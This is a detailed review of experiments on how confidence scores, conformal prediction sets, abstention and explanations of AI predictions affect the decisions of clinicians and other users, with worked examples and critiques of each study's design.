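In a study comparing five ways of communicating an AI's performance, 272 US adults recruited online guessed whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Predictions*). Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents this result as a lesson for doctors and designers, although the study did not test medical decisions.

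Each participant judged 40 people from details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of them. One of the five groups had no AI.

| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

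Behzad and colleagues estimated how reliable the AI was for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where it would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and for each person the screen showed how often the AI had been right about people in the same group.

Only the last two groups in the table did significantly better than the group without AI. So the 2026 article is right about overall accuracy and about similar cases, but an ordinary confidence score did at least as well. The comparison with the no-AI group is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited it separately and randomised only the other four.

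Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information gave fair warning of four (a figure below 80%) and was misleading about the other four (a figure above 80%). Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its confidence had about 0.6 times the odds of accepting an error when the confidence was below 80%, and about 2.8 times the odds when it was above 80%. For people who saw the AI's record on similar people, the ratios were about 0.55 and 1.9.

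People were more likely to accept the AI's confident errors when they saw its record on similar cases than when they saw no figure. The record seems to have misled them less than the confidence score did, but that difference was not significant. These results hardly support Gurney and colleagues' description of the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Both figures helped overall because people also followed the AI more often when it was right. The same display could easily do harm in a product whose errors mostly came with high confidence.

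Showing doctors a high overall accuracy figure for an AI may make them more confident without making their diagnoses more accurate. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026), in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, told trainee general practitioners either that an AI for skin lesions performed well or that it performed poorly. The description did not affect how they revised their diagnoses or how accurate they were, but the favourable one raised their confidence more. The AI did help them, and they showed some ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

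People also have trouble noticing when a confidence score is wrong. In the first of two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), miscalibrated scores were hard for participants to detect and led them to rely on the AI less appropriately and make worse decisions. In the second, telling participants how well calibrated the AI was helped them detect the miscalibration. Well-calibrated confidence can help people make better decisions. In Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, it improved the accuracy of 184 people solving logic puzzles by 20%. Puzzles and incomes are not much like medicine, though, and Behzad and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors seldom do.

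### Prediction sets

A system can list every diagnosis it rates as plausible, instead of attaching a number to just one. This list is called a prediction set, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding which diagnoses to include. The hospital first chooses the coverage, which is how often the list should contain the right diagnosis. The method works as follows for 90% coverage and a sample of 99 past patients.

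1. Take 99 patients whose true diagnosis is known and whose records played no part in training the model. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. (The general rule is to multiply the number of patients plus one by the coverage and round up, which here gives 100 × 0.9 = 90.) Suppose that the 90th score is 0.85.
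3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and show all those that score 0.85 or less. In this example, they are the diagnoses to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 12% for a blood clot in the lungs and 8% for chronic lung disease, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives her 93% for pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia, so a longer list means the model is less certain.

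If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list has a 90% chance of containing her diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model's lists will be long.

The 90% is an average over patients, and no individual patient has a guarantee. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and the lists include the right diagnosis for 855 (95%) of them. If the lists include the right diagnosis for only 45 of the 100 patients with rare conditions, total coverage is still 90%.

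Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, studied images of cells from cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. Only 52 of the 1,441 images in their calibration sample showed high-grade lesions, the most serious category. If new patients had the same mix, a system could omit high-grade lesions from every list that should include them and lose less than four percentage points of overall coverage.

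Hagos and colleagues also compared the lists with the labels that four experts gave to 438 test images. A list often contained at least one expert's label but also included labels that no expert had chosen, and the lists did not reflect well where the experts disagreed. Coverage alone overstated how well the method worked, because it does not count unnecessary labels as errors. The lists were also worse at revealing images unlike the training data than at revealing ambiguous ones, so a doctor might reasonably expect a long list for an unusual image and not get one.

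The guarantee is also an average over all the samples of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn, whereas a hospital will usually calibrate once and use the same cut-off for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, repeated the calibration many times on images of colon tissue, aiming for 90% coverage. With samples of 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave a coverage below 85%, and with 200 images that shortfall disappeared. Under the formula they discuss, the chance of such a shortfall is about 6% for a sample of 99. The obvious remedy is a larger sample. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, which compares skin-lesion predictions across groups of patients, used about 500 images.

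Guarantees about the worst errors need far more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that targets severe errors instead of all errors. In two of three imaging settings, it could certify overall that such errors stayed below 5%, but it could not certify 1% in any of them because that requires so many severe cases. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, an investigator who sees no errors still needs 299 severe cases, because 0.99 raised to the power 299 is just under 0.05. The paper's corrections for testing several claims at once raise the number further.

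The main test of whether the lists help people involved members of the public. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 of them for three tasks: naming objects in awkward photographs, recognising emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's top three answers every time, and some saw conformal sets. The sets and the top-three lists contained the right answer about equally often, so comparing them isolates the value of varying the list's length.

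Participants were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which suggests that people benefited mainly from learning when the model was sure. However, the model's first choice alone would have scored 67.2% on emotions, and it also beat the participants on names. When the model was weak on a particular kind of object, people who had its help tended to do worse than those who didn't.

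No group in this experiment saw a single answer with a confidence score, so the result doesn't show that a list is better than a number. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it is. The paper argues that the best way to use a prediction set isn't clearly defined, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly to weigh benefits against harms. In the example above, the 15% cut-off excluded a blood clot, which had a probability of 12%. If treating a clot is worthwhile above 10%, the list omits a diagnosis the doctor should act on. Showing the probabilities beside the list would avoid this but give her more to read.

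A list has a clearer advantage when it shows which test to do next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, describes a breast tumour for which the model listed three subtypes that differed in HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. The sensible response is to test for HER2 again before choosing a drug. Across the study's tasks, when the model's first choice was wrong, the list still contained the right label 79.7% of the time, though a pathologist could still have picked the wrong one from it. UCSF, a university hospital in San Francisco, has registered a randomised vignette study of whether showing a model's uncertainty improves clinicians' diagnoses.

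### A language model's stated confidence

The income model in Behzad and colleagues' experiment was a collection of decision trees, and its confidence was the average probability that the trees gave to the chosen answer. When a language model writes that it is 90% confident, it generates that figure as text, in the same way as the diagnosis before it. The figure may be well calibrated, but this isn't guaranteed, and fluent reasons around it can make it look better founded than it is. The only way to check is to collect many answers that the model gave with 90% confidence and count how many were right. A hospital would have to do this on its own kind of question, and repeat it when the supplier changes the model or the instructions.

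A related weakness is that some models answer when they lack the knowledge to do so. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites the medical benchmark MedQAbstain, on which language models often gave an answer despite having an explicit option to decline.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60% of the other 30, it gives 18 wrong answers, so about a fifth of the answers on the screen are wrong. If the other guesses on 10%, it gives three wrong answers. However, a low rate of guessing doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can also lower the rate by declining questions it would have got right. The rate also doesn't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

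Using several models is one way to rely less on a single model's assessment of its own output. Qazi and colleagues, whose first trial found automation bias in physicians trained in AI, tested this in 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

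According to the trial registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The average rating would set the colour of the light.

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
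| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few randomised results in which a reliability signal improved physicians' performance. It's encouraging, but the interval is wide and the benefit could be quite small. The average score also doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more of the planted errors, accepted more of the sound advice, or both.

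The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, but given what Schulz and colleagues found, the lights probably accounted for most of the effect. The lights also gave doctors new information, because they were based on three models' opinions of whether the recommendation was right. Those models can probably catch a planted error easily. They may miss mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, because whatever made a wrong answer plausible to ChatGPT may also make it plausible to other language models. If so, the lights would be orange or green for some of the errors that matter most in practice, and Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that this could make doctors more likely to accept those errors.

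The cut-off for red has a similar problem, because it compares the models' stated confidence with a measured accuracy. If the three models' confidence is typically 95% for recommendations that are right 80% of the time, a doubtful recommendation will seldom turn red. Calibrating their average confidence against cases with known answers first would fix this.

### When the system declines to answer

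A system can also withhold a suggestion that is likely to be wrong. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians who see no suggestion will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath.

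The condition has three common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. An AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. Every clinician treated nine patients on paper, the first three without the AI and the other six with it. For half of the clinicians, the system replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest. These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral to mean neither yes nor no. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or, in a few cases, right but withheld.

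| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians seem to have taken the absence of a heart failure score as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Another possible reason, Jabbour and colleagues suggest, is that the causes still on the screen came to mind more easily. The missed treatments matter because undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

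This result is somewhat uncertain because everyone did the cases without AI first. Tiredness or haste might explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both AI groups. The experiment also tested the system under favorable conditions, since the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong score. A real system would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong, and would show some wrong ones.

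Experience with decision support tools may help clinicians when a system defers. On deferral, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

Abstention might also change how people treat the suggestions that remain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) considers whether a system that sometimes declines to answer becomes more persuasive when it does answer, particularly to people who consider themselves experts. Such an effect would be useful where specialists reject too much good advice, but it would also make them accept more of the errors that the system failed to withhold.

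It is also difficult to get language models to decline at the right moments. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases, some of which experts had judged too incomplete for a diagnosis, and told the models that they could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the incomplete cases, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. Both are small models from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Permission to abstain seems to have changed how cautious the models were overall without helping them tell incomplete cases from complete ones.

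A doctor who receives a refusal from the model needs to know what to do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* notes that earlier work on abstention in medical language models did not distinguish between the possible next steps. If the model lacks a blood test, the message should request that test. If the case is unlike anything in the model's training data, more data from the same patient may not help, and the doctor should decide alone or call a colleague. Nobody in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw a line such as "Heart failure: not assessed, please check", which might have prevented some of the missed diuretics.

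## Whether explanations of a model's prediction improve decisions

A message such as "not assessed, please check" prompts a doctor to look for herself, but doesn't indicate what to look for. An explanation, meaning anything shown with a suggestion to indicate why the system made it, is supposed to give her something to check, so that she follows suggestions made for good reasons and rejects those made for bad ones.

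Most explanations in medical AI are post hoc, meaning separate software produces them after the model makes its prediction. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical decision support. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc methods, and the studies typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

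A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. The best-known method, SHAP, calculates each input's share using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis from blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Before it receives either value for a patient, its estimate is the baseline risk of 10%. With her lactate alone the estimate is 18%, with her blood pressure alone it is 14%, and with both it is 30%. The explanation divides the 20-point increase between the two inputs. How much each input adds depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages each input's contribution over both orders.

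| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Blood pressure first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 12 | 8 |

The screen then shows "lactate +12, blood pressure +8". Alone, lactate would add 8 points and blood pressure would add 4. The other 8 points appear only when the model has both values, and the method splits them equally between the two. A doctor can't tell from the display that 4 of lactate's 12 points depend on the blood pressure.

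With more inputs, the Shapley value of input i is the average, over every possible order, of

estimate with i and the inputs before it − estimate with only the inputs before it

Ten inputs can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually takes shortcuts. It also needs a definition of "without lactate", because most models can't run with a value missing. It commonly fills the gap with values from other patients, so the result depends on which patients the developer chose.

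Other methods divide the same prediction differently. Occlusion removes one input at a time from the complete set. In the example, it gives lactate 30 − 14 = 16 points and blood pressure 30 − 18 = 12, which add up to more than the 20 points available. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the patient's data. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model on the same patient and show their doctors different reasons, even if neither made a mistake.

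All these figures describe the model, not the cause of the illness. "Lactate +12" means that the model's estimate rose by an average of 12 points when it received the lactate value. It doesn't mean that lactate made the patient ill, or that lowering it would reduce her risk by 12 points. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, gives the same warning. A sepsis model might well attach a large positive value to an order for blood cultures, since doctors order them when they suspect sepsis. Cancelling the order would lower the model's estimate without helping the patient. Some physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment wanted a causal explanation, which Shapley values would not have given them.

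### Heat maps, past cases and counterfactuals

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. One way to make it is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad does this for many copies of the image with random noise added, then averages the results to remove speckle. Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid inside the network. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested a chest X-ray model with a 7-by-7 grid, so a single square covered a good part of a lung.

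A heat map shows where in an image the model detected something, but not what it detected. For example, colour over the lower left lung could indicate pneumonia, a collapsed lung or a collection of fluid.

An explanation can show the doctor similar past cases to compare with her patient. Some systems look for these cases after making the prediction, while others use the comparison to make it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues built a system of the second kind to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. It matches parts of the image to parts of images from its training data, much as a clinician might recall a 30-week fetus that looked the same.

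A counterfactual states what would have to be different for the output to change. For the patient in the example, it might read: "With a lactate of 1.5 instead of 4, the estimate would be 13%, below the alert threshold of 15%." The software finds it by searching for a small change to the inputs that alters the output. Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images because another model has to generate the altered image, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that there is little guarantee it will be medically plausible.

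Each kind of explanation answers a question about the model, which a busy clinician can easily mistake for a question about the patient.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Question it may seem to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | How much did this input move the model's estimate? | What is making the patient ill? |
| Heat map | Which parts of the image influenced the output? | Where is the disease? |
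| Similar past cases | Which known cases does the model treat as similar? | What will happen to this patient? |
| Counterfactual | Which change in the inputs would alter the output? | Which treatment would lower the risk? |

### Heat maps beside wrong predictions

Two experiments between 2021 and early 2023 tested whether heat maps help practising clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI rated how likely each of the three common causes was. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map on the patient's chest X-ray.

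Each clinician saw three cases with an ordinary model and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The university's own account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how much each display changed it.

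| | AI's ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the maps might have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. The result is still disappointing because the experiment gave heat maps a good chance to work. The model's reasoning was plainly wrong, and the maps showed it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Someone who doesn't know that a model can infer a patient's age from the bones might mistake colour over the ribs for an imprecise map of the lung behind them.

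In the other experiment, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to judge brain scans. They had to say whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, or a lower grade. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, answered again, saw a SmoothGrad heat map and answered a third time. The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

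The AI alone scored 88.0%, so a surgeon who accepted all its answers would have done about as well as the surgeons with both kinds of help. Jin and colleagues found that the surgeons improved mainly because their answers converged with the AI's. The heat maps gave no reasons or clinical descriptions that could have helped the surgeons spot a wrong prediction.

The surgeons also rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Of the four maps shown in the paper, one that accompanied a right prediction averaged 3.1 and one that accompanied a wrong prediction averaged 6.7, although the researchers raise a question about that tumour's official grade. A map that looks sensible is therefore not a reliable sign that the prediction is right.

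The design limited how much the heat maps could help, though. The AI was 88% accurate on 25 scans, so it made three errors, and each surgeon had only three chances to catch one. The surgeons also always saw the map last, after committing to an answer twice.

### Reasons that persuade whether or not they are right

A written reason can connect a suggestion with the patient's symptoms better than a patch of colour can. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested such reasons on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, once before and once after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, and the researchers planted none of its errors. Students earned more for accurate answers.

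The researchers randomly assigned the students to see recommendations with or without an explanation. For example, a recommendation without an explanation might only name appendicitis, while one with an explanation would also mention pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count. Across 3,855 decisions, the researchers measured accuracy as the final probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis.

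In the paper's headline result, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The paper's main results table gives slightly different figures.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

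A third version in the text gives +6.0 and −4.4. The effects have the same direction in all three versions, but the size of the net benefit depends on which is correct. The paper reports an overall gain of 3.2 points, which fits the second and third versions, while the headline figures would give 1.9.

Explanations improved students' accuracy on average. The researchers call their finding a paradox, but it is an ordinary trade-off between gains when the AI is right and losses when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, explanations would lower average accuracy only if students lost nearly three points or more on its errors for every point they gained on its correct answers. They lost about 0.8 points. If the effects in the table stayed the same, explanations would reduce average accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time.

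Explanations did not help students tell right advice from wrong. They brought students closer to the AI's choice whether that choice was right or wrong. Students with explanations averaged about 71%, less than the 73% they would have scored by putting all their points on the AI's choice every time.

The harm was mainly to students whose first choice was right. When the AI was wrong, the average percentage these students gave the correct diagnosis fell from 80% to 36% after a recommendation without an explanation, and to 21% after one with an explanation. The paper's introduction attributes the difference between 36% and 21% to students who were uncertain, but the results describe students who started with the right diagnosis, who were not necessarily uncertain. Students who started out wrong when the AI was right benefited most. They ended up giving the correct diagnosis 75% without an explanation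 and 88% with one.

Khanna and colleagues also varied whether the AI named one diagnosis or gave probabilities for several. Students who saw probabilities resisted wrong advice better, but explanations weakened that resistance. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities made the correct diagnosis 18% of the time, compared with 10% for those who saw a single diagnosis. With an explanation, the figures were 12% and 7%. Adding a persuasive explanation to probabilities may therefore reduce the caution that the probabilities were meant to encourage.

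The researchers calculate that showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. No student used such a system, and it would work only if the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

The form of an explanation affects how persuasive it is. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases, then saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice came as a result alone, as a result with SHAP values, or with an explanation in clinical terms. The researchers used six cases for each form and varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour one form. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than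 with either of the other two forms.

The experiment also measured trust, satisfaction and usability, all of which rose and fell with acceptance. None of these measures shows whether the clinicians accepted the right advice.

People may like a clinical explanation partly because it is written in words. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students seemed to prefer occlusion to SHAP, but when the researchers accounted for format, most of that preference turned out to be for text over charts. A hospital that surveys its doctors about two explanation methods could likewise mistake a preference for text for a preference for one method if it shows one as a sentence and the other as a bar chart.

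### How clinicians differ, and where they look

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and matching past images. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.6 for the second). The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

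The clinicians' overall agreement with the model changed little, from 70% of images before they saw its explanations to 73% afterwards, but individual clinicians responded differently. One clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model every time at both stages. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but the clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved.

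Nicolson and colleagues also classified reliance by whether the model's estimate was better than the clinician's own. By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant change. Explanations made clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but did not increase their trust in the model. They may have trusted it less, perhaps because the explanations didn't match how they judged an image.

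With ten people, some of this variation is probably chance, and the explanations always came in the final stage, when everyone had more practice. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements rather than by eye. The study is a good reason to look at individual results in a larger trial, but a hospital can't use it to decide which staff should see explanations.

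Eye tracking can show what people look at less when they are given an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts, to accept or decline an AI's suggested changes to a rota. Each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without. A typical suggestion was to give a nurse the day off, and a typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing".

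| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The planners shifted their attention from the rota, where they could have checked the suggestion, to the suggestion itself and the reason given for it. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that explanations "substituted for" independent checking and that planners took them as reassurance. The researchers compare this with research on "placebic" explanations, which raise trust regardless of their content.

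This reading is plausible, but participants may have spent a smaller share of their time on the rota simply because the explanations gave them more text to read. The number of seconds they spent on the rota did not change reliably. The results also don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so we don't know whether spending a smaller share of their time on the rota led to worse decisions. Three participants didn't notice the explanations.

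The study also suggests that explaining a display may not be enough for people to understand it. The planners saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. Many looked for uncertainty where the band was highest instead of where it was widest, even though a note on the screen explained how to read it.

Doctors may also pay little extra attention to explanations when an AI's advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care physicians as they treated a mannequin with sepsis. The AI's screen showed a recommended dose and four kinds of explanation, including similar past cases and the importance of each input. Unsafe recommendations drew more looks than safe ones (an average of 962 against 704), but almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation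 itself. The explanations may have been of little use to the physicians, because they were identical for safe and unsafe advice about the same patient. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference in attention to the explanations.

### Whether the explanation makes an error easier to detect

These results fit the argument that, because a doctor already has the suggestion, an explanation improves her decision only if it helps her work out whether the suggestion is right. For that, explanations of wrong suggestions have to look different from explanations of right ones, and seeing the difference has to take her less effort than solving the case herself.

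Suppose an AI is right for 80 of 100 patients, and its explanation looks sensible to the doctor for 72 of those 80. The value of the explanation depends on how often it also looks sensible for the 20 patients the AI gets wrong.

| Wrong suggestions with a sensible-looking explanation | Chance the AI is right if the explanation looks sensible | Chance the AI is right if it looks odd |
|---|---|---|
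| 17 of 20 | 72 of 89 (81%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 6 of 20 | 72 of 78 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

In the top row, a sensible-looking explanation raises the chance that the AI is right only slightly, from 80% to 81%. If the doctor's confidence rises by more than that, she will over-rely on the AI. In the bottom row, an odd explanation is a strong signal to check the patient again.

The neurosurgeons' results fit this argument well. A competent model will look mostly at the tumour, whether it is a glioblastoma or a lower grade, so its heat map will often look much the same for either answer. Khanna and colleagues' results fit too. A language model can find real symptoms to support a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers note that its explanations of correct and incorrect advice were similarly rich.

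Jabbour and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the argument that explanations help when they make errors easy to detect, because a map that highlights bone looks different from one that highlights a lung. The clinicians may not have known what the difference meant, in which case the error may not have been easy for them to detect. But if every failure is explained this way, the argument can never be shown to be wrong. Testing it requires someone to judge, before the operators see the explanations, whether they make errors easy to detect.

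Kayser and colleagues came close to doing this. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation of an AI's chest X-ray finding was, from 1 to 7. Then 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 X-rays, some with only the AI's finding and others with a heat map, a written explanation or both added. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The researchers sorted the explanations into four types.

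| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

An explanation can be correct when the AI is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow in the lungs but the model attributes the shadow to bleeding and the real cause is something else. Explanations helped participants when they were convincing or revealing, and harmed them when they were confusing or misleading. This is what the argument predicts. (Written explanations on their own led to significant over-reliance, which adding a heat map reduced.)

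The result implies that making every explanation more accurate would turn confusing explanations into convincing ones when the AI was right, but revealing explanations into misleading ones when it was wrong. The overall effect would depend on how often the AI was wrong and how much each change helped or hurt participants. Kayser and colleagues also chose their images so that good and poor explanations were about equally common, and a product could have a very different mix.

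The nurse-scheduling study suggests that an explanation that makes checking easier may not help if it also makes checking seem unnecessary. The reason "Reduction of overstaffing" is easy to check, because a planner can count the names on that shift. Yet planners spent a smaller share of their time on the rota when they had this reason.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. Strong and colleagues describe a study that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall performance, which combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones. But a combined score can rise because people accept more good advice, even if they become worse at rejecting bad advice, as in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also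 reports better accuracy with explanations, but the study tested only correct advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar attributions mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions were less clear. In several studies, showing similar past cases or explanations based on clinical concepts improved both. This pattern fits the argument, because a clinician can compare a past case or a named feature with the image in front of her. But the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, so the pattern may not hold in better studies.

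### Acceptance, faults in the model and audit

Explanations can be used to increase clinicians' acceptance of AI advice as well as to catch errors on the ward, which helps when clinicians reject too much sound advice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an accurate AI too little weight, and an explanation might have led them to give it more. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that an AI's advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation. A hospital could reasonably want this effect from a model it had tested thoroughly and found more accurate than its staff, if the model's remaining errors were not especially dangerous.

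Clinicians also say they want explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians valued explanations mainly for complex or unfamiliar cases. Explanations mattered most to them when a tool was new, and less once they had learned from experience how useful it was.

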